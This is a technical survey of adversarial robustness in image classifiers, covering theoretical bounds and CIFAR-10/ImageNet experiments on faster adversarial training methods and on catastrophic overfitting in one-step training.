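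The true requirement may be far lower. Real pictures probably lie near a surface with many fewer than 3,072 dimensions, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and most combinations of pixel values look like static. If that surface curves suitably, the theorem holds with its dimension in place of d. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly over 10 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 40 for ImageNet. A dimension of 40 for CIFAR-10 would lower the requirement to 2 million parameters. However, a small surface behaves as though it had more dimensions, so these estimates may not be the right ones to use.

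Bubeck and Sellke's own prediction for ImageNet depends heavily on this choice. They suggest that good robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call the exercise highly speculative. Robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. The prediction assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension in the low thousands. With the usual 1.28 million training images and a dimension of 40, the same formula gives 51 million parameters, fewer than those networks already had.

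The theorem also concerns the fit to training data under the ℓ2 norm, and doesn't directly bound robust accuracy on new pictures. It doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one, improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor. Theorists are still extending the result. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) treats a broad family of distributions that includes Gaussians.

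### Clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually lose some clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no amount of data or computation can prevent this loss.

The label y is +1 or −1. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d further features equals η·y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η can be 3/√d. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, so each of these features predicts the label barely better than a coin flip. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time.

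An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, and a classifier that averages them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature is much too large for this attacker to flip, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19·δ in this problem. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The bound comes from the 5% of inputs whose first feature is wrong. When the attacker reverses the weak features of an ordinary input, it looks exactly like one of these rare inputs from the other class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can mislabel at most a fifth of the rare inputs, so it mislabels at least four-fifths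 of the attacked ordinary inputs. Ordinary inputs are 95% of the total, so at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19%, are labelled correctly.

This conflict requires classes that overlap, as the Gaussian features here do. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes of real images overlap by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest one with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and some of ImageNet's classes.

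| Dataset | Twice the budget (2ε) | Smallest distance between training pictures | Smallest distance from a test to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

After Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures in the last two datasets, every distance between classes is more than twice the perturbation budget. They then prove that if different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate against every perturbation smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A picture perturbed by less than r stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other.

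This classifier needs to know every possible member of each class, but a trainer has only a sample. The theorem therefore shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists without showing how to learn it. Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that even where such a classifier exists, the best current models may get some of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it in robust training. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the training methods, because the robust networks they tested did much better on training pictures than on test pictures. On this evidence, overlapping classes are unlikely to limit accuracy at the usual budgets, but learning a robust and accurate classifier could still take a lot of data and computation.

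### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a problem in which a robust classifier exists and the data contain enough information to identify it, but finding it takes too much computation. They proved this in the statistical query model, where an algorithm can query only averages over the data, not individual examples, and the answers have a small error. Most known learning algorithms, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, work through averages like these.

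The inputs are Gaussian noise in all but a few secret directions. Along those directions, the two classes cluster around different, alternating sets of points. Both sets of clusters have the same mean, variance and many higher moments as a Gaussian. Anyone who knows the secret directions can identify the class, even after a moderate perturbation. An algorithm that gets only averages can't tell the classes apart unless it happens to query nearly the right directions, and there are exponentially many to try.

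Bubeck and colleagues append a value to each input, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. Ordinary training can use this value to separate the classes perfectly, but an attacker with a budget larger than ρ can erase it. Learning a robust classifier then takes a number of queries exponential in d, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

This proof needs no unproven assumption, so it still stands in late 2026. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples in other ways, and nobody has shown that natural images are hard in the same sense. The record CIFAR-10 network has 73.71% robust accuracy, so natural images are clearly easier than this problem, where an efficient algorithm can barely beat chance.

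A sequel, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), covers every polynomial-time algorithm but relies on an assumption. The task is to tell random bits from the output of a generator that uses a number N, the product of two secret primes. This is easy with the primes but intractable without them under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell squares from certain non-squares modulo N without knowing its factors. An efficient way to factor N would break the assumption.

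No public result had done so by early December 2026. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm as of 25 November. On 1 December, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that social media claims of a break in RSA, an encryption system that relies on factoring being hard, were false.

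The sequel's hardness result is now in some doubt, however. The next day, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a US government statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had then confirmed that a new discovery was valid but declined to name the algorithms. If it turns out to be an efficient factoring method, the hardness result will no longer hold, though the original theorem still will.

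### The missing bound on attack steps

None of these theorems sets a minimum number of attack steps during training. The bounds on data and parameters apply to any training method, and the two constructions that nearly match them work without attacks, one by averaging labelled examples and the other by storing them. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their problem, a standard linear classifier needs training on worst-case perturbations to become robust. One step is enough for this, because FGSM finds the worst case for a linear model exactly. In the statistical query problem, extra steps wouldn't help, because no practical number of gradient computations is sufficient.

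The NP-hardness of computing robust accuracy doesn't supply the missing bound either, because it applies to exact answers for arbitrary networks. PGD only approximates the worst case, and a trainer can choose a network that is easier to check. For example, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, for which a guaranteed minimum robust accuracy is easy to compute. The theorems give reasons to expect robustness to need more images and larger networks, but no reason to expect each image to need the 23 forward passes of ten-step training instead of the 5 of one-step training.

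## Experiments that shorten or reuse the attack

No theorem sets a minimum number of attack steps, so researchers have had to find out by experiment how much of the attack they can leave out. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the attack took 1,813 of the 2,027 minutes of ten-step training on CIFAR-10, so shortening it could save a lot of time.

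The possible speed-up is also limited. By the K + 1 count, removing a ten-step attack would make training 11 times faster, and replacing it with a one-step attack would make it 5.5 times faster. Any larger speed-up must come partly from another change, such as fewer epochs or a smaller network, which could usually speed up multi-step training too. Most of the methods below date from 2019 and 2020, and the newest from 2024, so the timings come from older GPUs and only the ratios are still useful.

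### "Free" training

A single backward pass can compute both the input gradient for an attack step and the weight gradients for an update. In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues used this to build "free" adversarial training, in which every pass both updates the weights and improves the perturbation. One pass gives only one perturbation step, which is a weak attack, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row. It also divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

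With m = 8 and ε = 8, one batch goes as follows:

1. The program adds the perturbation left over from the previous batch to the new pictures. For the very first batch, this perturbation is zero.
2. It runs the perturbed pictures forward and backward once, which gives the weight gradients and the input gradient.
3. It updates the weights. It also moves every value of the perturbation by 8 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to between −8 and 8.
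4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on the same pictures seven more times, each time with the newest weights and the newest perturbation.
5. It keeps the final perturbation as the starting point for the next batch.

Each batch is replayed eight times, so the eighth weight update uses a perturbation that has already had seven steps on the same images. Each step is as large as the whole perturbation budget, so each value in the perturbation can only be −8, 0 or 8. A 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 runs through the data with eight replays each, or 200 forward-backward passes per image. PGD-7 would need 1,600 for the same 200 epochs.

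Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a wide 32-layer network:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, the method took five minutes longer than ordinary training and about a seventh as long as PGD-7, and it produced a slightly more robust network than PGD-7 did. The network was still more robust when the attack was given ten random restarts (46.33% against 45.53%), and the adversarial images made from it resembled the wrong class, as they do for PGD-trained networks. Clean accuracy falls steadily as m rises, so the choice of m matters. Gupta, Dube and Verma, in *Improving the affordability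 of robustness training for DNNs*, object that choosing it may take several training runs, which would cancel part of the time saved.

Free training made it practical for small groups to train robust networks on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues trained a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, on one workstation with four GPUs in under 50 hours. Two earlier efforts had used 53 and 128 GPUs, though they trained against a different kind of attack, which tries to make the network assign a picture to one chosen class. At ε = 2/255 and m = 4, the ResNet-50 classified 43.4% of pictures correctly under a 50-step attack and 64.4% of clean pictures, while an ordinary network classified 76.0% of clean pictures correctly.

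Free training did not match multi-step training there, however. At ε = 4/255, it reached 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack, while PGD-2 reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long to train. Shafahi and colleagues closed nearly all of this gap by free-training a 152-layer network instead of a 50-layer one. The larger network took about 2.4 times as long to train, which cuts the time saved over PGD-2 to about 30%, and it needs more computation for every prediction.

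### "Fast" training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to FGSM, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak to train against. Their change was to start from a random point:

δ₀ = a random value between −ε and ε for each input value

δ = clip[ δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ₀, y)) ], with α = 1.25ε

The program then updates the weights on x + δ. With ε = 8, each step has length 10. A value that starts at 5 goes to 15 and is clipped to 8 if the gradient is positive, or goes to −5 if it is negative. About 62% of the values end up at the limit of ±8, whereas FGSM from a zero start puts nearly all of them there. As with any one-step attack, each batch needs two forward-backward passes.

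Robust accuracy depends heavily on the training attack's starting point and step size. Wong and colleagues trained several versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a 50-step attack and ten restarts. The version above reached 46.06% robust accuracy. A random start with a step of exactly ε gave 44.01%, and starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37%. Starting from zero and using a random start with a step of 2ε both gave 0.00% because of catastrophic overfitting.

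Wong and colleagues also took two shortcuts from a public competition for fast ordinary training. The first is a cyclic learning rate, which rises linearly from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, and lets a network train in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The second is half-precision arithmetic, which stores most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 and runs faster on recent GPUs. With everything combined, they reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.34 minutes. On the same hardware, the original PGD-7 code took 4,966 minutes and the original free code took 674.

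### How much of the speed-up came from the attack?

That is a 783-fold speed-up over PGD-7, far beyond the ceiling for any change to the attack. Fortunately, Wong and colleagues also gave the other two methods the same network, learning-rate schedule and arithmetic, and measured how long each took to reach 45%:

| Method | Runs through the data | Pairs of passes per picture | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
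| PGD-7 | 10 | 80 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8 | 10, with 8 replays each | 80 | 17.44 |
| Fast | 15 | 30 | 6.34 |

Switching from seven steps to one therefore made training 2.8 times faster. Each epoch was 4.1 times faster, close to the factor of 4 expected from the K + 1 count, but fast training needed 15 epochs instead of 10. The other factor of 284 came from changes unrelated to the attack. Cutting 205 epochs to 10 accounts for a factor of 20.5, and the remaining factor of 13.9 comes from half precision and a much smaller network than the one in the original code. Half precision probably contributed less than the smaller network, since on ImageNet it shortened fast training only from 14.6 to 12.1 hours.

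Free training lost its advantage over PGD-7 in this comparison. It benefited less from the cyclic schedule, so it needed the same number of passes to reach the same robustness.

Fast training matched the older published result for PGD training (45.8%) but not Wong and colleagues' own PGD result, although they describe the two methods as equally effective. With the new schedule, PGD-7 reached 50.69% in 68.8 minutes, 4.6 percentage points more than fast training reached in 12.2 minutes. Several of the other experiments below also use a baseline of 46% or 47%, which seems to have been low because of a poor schedule rather than any limit to multi-step training. Recent results in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) support this. With every method trained under equal conditions, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.3% for free training, 43.1% for fast training and 50.5% for multi-step training with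 weight averaging.

A network trained with a one-step method may only appear robust. Wong and colleagues ruled this out on MNIST with an exact solver, which proves for each digit whether any perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. They used networks small enough for the solver to finish. At ε = 0.1, it certified 96.8% of digits for the fast network and 96.7% for the PGD network, and no stronger attack can lower these numbers. The solver can't handle CIFAR-10 networks, so the results there still depend on the attack used.

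For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues also shortened training by starting with small versions of the images and moving to larger ones. Fast training took 12.1 hours on four GPUs, while free training took 52.2 hours on the same machine, or 38.8 with half precision. At ε = 2/255, the fast and free networks had nearly the same robust accuracy (43.4% and 43.3%), but the fast network had lower clean accuracy, 60.9% against 64.4%. At ε = 4/255, the gap in clean accuracy grew to five points. When free training used the fast schedule and the same amount of computation, it reached 27.8% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, against 30.2% for fast training, though Wong and colleagues did not try to tune it.

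### Recomputing only the first layer

An input gradient is the product of two parts. The first, p, is how the loss changes with each output of the first layer, and computing it takes a full forward and backward pass. The second is how those outputs change with the input, which takes very little computation. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compute p once and hold it fixed for several attack steps. They justify this with optimal control theory, which shows that the perturbation interacts directly only with the first layer's weights.

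The method, YOPO-m-n, computes p with a full pass, takes n attack steps with p fixed, and does this m times per batch. It then adds up the weight gradients from the m perturbations and updates the weights once. YOPO-5-3 therefore takes 15 attack steps but needs only five full passes for them. YOPO-m-1 is essentially free training, except that free training updates the weights after every pass.

The extra steps may add less than their number suggests. If the first layer is a plain convolution (a weighted sum), its derivative is constant. With p also fixed, all n steps point in the same direction and amount to one step n times as long.

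On CIFAR-10 with a wide 34-layer network, YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20 after 476 minutes of training. PGD-10 training reached 47.04% in 2,713 minutes, and free training reached 47.00% in 667 minutes. YOPO-3-5, a more aggressive version, took 299 minutes but reached only 43.04%. Shafahi and colleagues later matched the best YOPO result by running free training with the same network and batch size and m = 10, which reached 48.03%.

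Fewer passes explain only part of this speed-up. According to Zhang and colleagues, an epoch of YOPO-5-3 takes about as much computation as an epoch of PGD-5, but their PGD-5 run took 1,574 minutes. Fewer passes should therefore account for the drop from 2,713 to 1,574 minutes, and the further drop to 476 presumably comes from training for fewer epochs.

### Carrying perturbations over between epochs

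PGD usually restarts near the original image in every epoch, although the network has changed only a little since the last one. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples made from any of the three previous epochs' networks kept at least 93% of their effect on the current network, far more than examples made from separately trained copies. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs built up a perturbation that raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step attack.

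The ATTA method stores a perturbation for every training picture, loads it in the next epoch, improves it with one or a few steps, trains on the result and stores it again. Training programs usually shift and flip each picture at random, so a stored perturbation would no longer line up with its picture. ATTA therefore keeps the perturbation on a slightly larger, padded copy of the picture, shifts and flips the two together, and reverses these changes before storing the result. Without this correction, robust accuracy was 42.55% instead of 50.96%. The network also changes quickly early in training, which makes old perturbations useless, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA discards them all every ten epochs and starts new ones.

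With one step per epoch, ATTA took 134 minutes on CIFAR-10 and reached 50.96% accuracy under PGD-20, while PGD-10 took 2,027 minutes and reached 47.07%. This 15-fold speed-up is again above the ceiling of 5.5, so the shorter attack explains only part of it. ATTA with ten steps per epoch uses as many attack steps as PGD-10 but took only 690 minutes, most likely because it trained for just 40 epochs. Going from ten steps to one cut the time from 690 to 134 minutes, a factor of 5.1, which is about what the shorter attack should save.

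ATTA's higher robustness is harder to explain. The ten-step version reached 54.33%, and 52.6% under PGD-100, where PGD-10 training reached 46.77%. Perturbations that build up over several epochs may be stronger, but the shorter schedule could also have helped.

ATTA needs storage that the other methods don't. A padded CIFAR picture has 4,800 values, so all 50,000 pictures take about 1 GB at four bytes per value. For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the perturbations would take about 190 GB even at one byte per value, and the program has to read and rewrite them in every epoch. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless trained an ImageNet network in 97 hours on one GPU, with two steps per epoch. It was about as robust as the free network (43.5% against 43.4% at ε = 2/255), but its clean accuracy was lower (60.7% against 64.4%).

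### Attacking in only part of training

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a network needs to train on adversarial examples from the start. They saved the network's weights throughout a PGD-10 training run, generated adversarial examples from each saved version and tested the final network on them. It classified the examples from early epochs almost as accurately as clean images. Zheng and colleagues' finding is consistent with this because they looked at neighbouring epochs, and perturbations keep their effect for a few epochs but not for a whole training run.

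In delayed adversarial training, the network learns from clean images first and switches to PGD-10 examples when the training loss levels off, meaning that the loss is within a set percentage of its average over the last few epochs. The switch has to come before the schedule first lowers the learning rate. When Gupta and colleagues switched later, both clean and robust accuracy were lower because the weights could no longer change enough to adapt.

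On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, training time fell from 14.7 to 7.8 hours, which corresponds to a switch around epoch 85 of 155. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 49.7%, compared with 48.5% for full adversarial training, and clean accuracy rose by about a percentage point. When both methods used early stopping, the run with the switch took 4.1 hours and reached 53.6% robust accuracy, while full adversarial training took 10.9 hours and reached 49.2%.

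The saving is limited, however. The learning rate first drops after epoch 100, and ordinary training takes 2.2 hours, so even the latest safe switch would save only about 55% of the time. With an accelerated schedule, the measured saving fell to 28%. Delayed training also may not preserve robustness in other set-ups. *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (Gong, 2023) reports that it lowered a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 46.26% to 43.08%.

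### Approximating the gradient

Gong's own method computes one true input gradient per batch and estimates the others. If J is the gradient at the clean picture and H the matrix of second derivatives, then for a small perturbation δ,

gradient at x + δ ≈ J + H·δ

Calculating the matrix H would take far too much computation, so Gong's main version replaces it with J·Jᵀ, which needs only the gradient already available. The program then runs the usual ten attack steps with the estimated gradients.

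This substitution has a consequence that Gong does not discuss. With H = J·Jᵀ, the estimate becomes

J + J·(Jᵀδ) = (1 + Jᵀδ) · J

The bracket is a single number, and it stays positive unless δ is predicted to lower the loss by more than 1, whereas the attack changes δ to raise the loss. The signs therefore never change, and all ten steps go in the same direction. Gong takes ten steps of 1/255 from a random start, which is equivalent to one step of 10/255. This is almost the same attack as in fast training, except that Gong computes the gradient at the clean picture and Wong and colleagues compute it at the random starting point. If this reasoning is right, a single longer step would save even more time than Gong measured, and the method could suffer the same sudden collapse.

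The results are similar to those of other one-step methods. On CIFAR-10 with a narrower WideResNet-28, training time fell from 1,345 to 537 minutes, robust accuracy fell from 47.07% to 46.27%, and clean accuracy rose from 87.72% to 90.34%. For a small ResNet-18, training time fell by only 30%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell by about two percentage points, from baselines that were only between 12% and 15%. Gong also combined the method with delayed training and early stopping, which cut a ResNet-50's training time from 563 to 119 minutes but lowered its robust accuracy from 46.26% to 42.73%.

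### Fine-tuning a compressed network

Another way to save computation is to start from an ordinary network that is already trained. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning of Compressed Neural Networks*, took a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and compressed it either by pruning, which removed the half of its filters with the smallest weights, or by quantisation, which rounded its numbers to 8-bit integers. They then trained the compressed network against a 20-step attack for only three epochs.

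Full adversarial training took about 118 minutes, fine-tuning an uncompressed network took 14, and fine-tuning a compressed one took about 10. Robust accuracy was 57.0% for the pruned network and 60.0% for the quantised one, compared with 57.2% for full adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.0% and 84.2%, respectively. Pruning also reduces the compute needed for each later prediction.

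These times leave out the 300 epochs of ordinary training that produced the starting network. At three forward passes per picture per epoch, that training takes 900 passes per picture. Full adversarial training in this study, which runs for 20 epochs against a 20-step attack, takes 860. The method therefore saves computation only for people who already have an ordinarily trained network.

The robust accuracies also need to be tested with a stronger attack. Thorsteinsson and colleagues used the same PGD attack for training and evaluation, and they suggest AutoAttack as a check for future work. Their figures are well above the 50.7% that Wong and colleagues measured under a stronger attack for a PGD-trained network of similar size. Separately, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images cut the quantised network's robust accuracy from 58.1% to 4.0%, which matters to anyone compressing a robust network.

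### Savings and losses compared

The table gives each method's CIFAR-10 result next to the multi-step baseline from the same study. The rows are not comparable with one another because the studies used different networks, GPUs, schedules and test attacks.

| Method | Training time, multi-step → cheaper | Robust accuracy, multi-step → cheaper | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 8 | 5,418 → 785 min | 45.8% → 46.8% | About 1 point of clean accuracy; robustness on ImageNet; no time saved over PGD-7 under a fast schedule |
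| Fast | 68.8 → 12.2 min | 50.7% → 46.1% | Robust accuracy; reliability, because of catastrophic overfitting |
| YOPO-5-3 | 2,713 → 476 min | 47.0% → 48.0% | About half a point of clean accuracy; simple code, since the first layer needs separate treatment |
| Carried-over perturbations, one step | 2,027 → 134 min | 47.1% → 51.0% | About 2 points of clean accuracy; storage for every picture's perturbation |
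| Delayed attack | 14.7 → 7.8 hours | 48.5% → 49.7% | Most of the possible saving; about 3 points of robustness in Gong's test |
| Approximated gradient | 1,345 → 537 min | 47.1% → 46.3% | About 1 point of robust accuracy, more on CIFAR-100 |
| Fine-tuning, quantised network | 118 → about 10 min | 57.2% → 60.0% | About 1.5 points of clean accuracy; needs a trained network to start from |

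## Why one-step training can collapse, and how the repaired methods compare

Fast training with a one-step attack can fail suddenly partway through a run. The network loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack used in training, so the training loss looks normal. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, caused the two 0% results of Wong and colleagues. Many repairs now exist, based on different ideas about the cause, and they vary a lot in how much computation they need and how reliably they work.

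### What happens during a collapse

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy, measured after each epoch with PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images, fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

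An epoch here has 383 batches, so Pan repeated the training and saved the weights much more often. The fall took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Between two saved copies 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over those batches, the cosine between the directions of the FGSM training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. FGSM was therefore no longer finding harmful perturbations, and the network was in effect training on clean images, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy.

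A quick check with a weak attack during training can miss the collapse and even suggest that robustness is improving. When Pan used an attack with three steps of 2/255, which moves each value by at most 6/255 from its starting point, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86%. This is another case of gradient masking.

The images lost their robustness at different times, and about 16% of the initially robust ones failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures tended to have a smaller margin, which is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Their median margin was 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest. In a second, separately trained network, images lost their robustness in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

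The cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which provides a short warning period. That period is less than an epoch, so none of the once-per-epoch statistics that Pan tried was a reliable warning sign.

### Why training does not undo the damage

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, using a decay of 0.9995, which covers roughly the last 2,000 batches or five epochs. The averaged network held 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Pan then measured what lies between the averaged weights w̄ and the current weights w by evaluating networks along the straight line

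w(α) = w̄ + α · (w − w̄)

where α = 0 gives the averaged network and α = 1 the current one. Pan did this for 12 pairs of saved weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the training attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, however, the network lost between 69% and 77% of its robust accuracy, with the steepest drop starting between α = 0.6 and α = 0.8.

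Gradient descent moves the weights along a direction v by −η · ⟨∇L, v⟩ on average, where η is the learning rate and ⟨∇L, v⟩ is the slope of the loss along v. The loss is nearly flat between the two networks, so this slope is close to zero and training has almost no tendency to move the weights back.

Pan's explanation for the robustness of the average is less convincing. It treats movement along flat directions as random drift that averaging cancels. But if the random steps accumulate, the squared drift grows in proportion to the number of batches, and the squared drift of the running average of the weights grows about a third as fast. Averaging would then delay the collapse without preventing it. The training curves that Pan took from an earlier benchmark partly support this. In four of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later, and in the other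 seven it had not collapsed by the end of training. In all nine CIFAR-100 runs that collapsed, the averaged network also collapsed, 1 to 29 epochs later.

The drift may not be random. Resetting the weights to their average fails to rescue plain FGSM training, the method used for the line measurements, and Pan attributes this failure to a steady bias in the training. The flat loss therefore explains only why the weights don't return, not what moves them away.

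### Curvature, and attacks that overshoot

One explanation for the collapse is that training makes the loss so curved that a full-sized FGSM step overshoots the harmful region. GradAlign, a method from 2020, penalises this curvature directly. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes it as increasing the cosine between the loss gradients at the clean image and at a randomly perturbed copy.

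GradAlign's penalty contains gradients, so training has to differentiate through a gradient calculation, which takes much more computation than an ordinary backward pass. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, longer than the 28,575 seconds of the multi-step training it was meant to replace.

N-FGSM makes the perturbations more varied instead. It starts from random noise that can exceed the budget, takes one gradient step, and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. It needs no extra passes and took 1,941 seconds in the benchmark, compared with 1,996 for plain FGSM.

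Varied perturbations may help because a collapsed network has adapted to one perturbation size. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested such a network with FGSM steps of many lengths. The network classified most images correctly after a step of 6/255 but failed after a step of only 2/255 in the same direction. They call this epsilon overfitting.

Their own method, SORA, estimates how far the attack should go. Let the slope of the loss along the attack direction be 1 at the start of a step and v at the end. If the slope falls steadily, it reaches zero after 1/(1 − v) steps, and that is where the loss peaks. SORA therefore uses a step length of

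α* = 0.02 / (1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε

and gives every input value its own random step between 0 and α*. If v is 0.5, α* is 0.04, or about 10/255. With ε = 8/255, the maximum of 16/255 applies whenever v is above 0.68.

Measuring v takes almost no extra computation. The attack already computes the gradient at the starting point, and the backward pass for the weight update can also compute the gradient at the attacked image if it continues to the input. SORA uses a running average of v from earlier batches, so it needs the same two forward and two backward passes as training with a random start.

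Teymourian and colleagues call the cosine between these two gradients PertAlign, and it also gives early warning of collapse. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. So curvature appears before robustness is lost, but it could still be an early symptom of another cause.

The adaptive step matters more on some datasets than on others. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so it was nearly the same as using a random step length with a fixed upper limit. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the step length kept changing, and removing the rule for choosing it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%.

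### Penalties for changing the answer

Another group of repairs penalises the difference between the network's scores for the clean image, z, and for the attacked image, z′. You and Lee give a mathematical reason for doing so. They prove that the loss on the attacked image is never more than

L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + ¼ · ‖z′ − z‖²

Suppose there are two classes, the clean scores are (2, 0), the attacked scores are (1, 1), and the first class is correct. The clean loss is 0.13 and the attacked loss is 0.69. The three terms of the formula are 0.13, 0.24 and 0.50. They add up to 0.87, which is above the attacked loss, so the bound holds. Training on this sum instead of the attacked loss lowers the clean loss and discourages large changes in the scores under attack.

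The bound applies only to the perturbation the attack found. If the one-step attack becomes harmless, z′ hardly differs from z and the penalty is small, however badly the network does under PGD. Such a penalty can make a collapse less likely, but it can't reliably correct one that has already happened.

NuAT, one of the most robust one-step methods, applies a similar penalty to a whole batch. It arranges the score differences in a matrix with one row per image and penalises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Teymourian and colleagues count four forward and two backward passes per batch for NuAT. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it took about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM.

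### Perturbations that give away the answer

The attacker uses an image's correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. A network could then learn to predict the label from the perturbation instead of the image. LIET, a 2025 method, is meant to prevent this by removing label information during training. It took 1.3 times as long as plain FGSM in the benchmark.

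Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer whenever the input contains a small trigger pattern. They tested the idea at ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget, where collapse is more common. Training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-10. Adding a term that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class kept training stable, and accuracy ended at 34.0%.

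This supports the idea that patterns shared by a class contribute to the collapse. However, the term also makes perturbations more varied, which could help for the same reasons that N-FGSM works. Another of their results fits the backdoor account less easily. The perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in a healthy network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one, where a trigger for each class should have kept them apart. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers are only a small part of each perturbation.

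They also found that collapsed networks have a few unusually large weights, and designed a penalty for these outliers. For a weight w in a layer whose average absolute weight is m, the penalty is approximately

exp( |w − m| / m − 10 ) · |w − m|

A weight that differs from m by the size of m gets a factor of e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001, so the penalty hardly affects it. A weight that differs by 15 times that size gets a factor of e⁵, or about 148. With this penalty, all three runs at ε = 16/255 stayed stable and ended with 36.2% accuracy under PGD-10. GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at the same budget, so its penalty doesn't always prevent a collapse, at least at the strength used.

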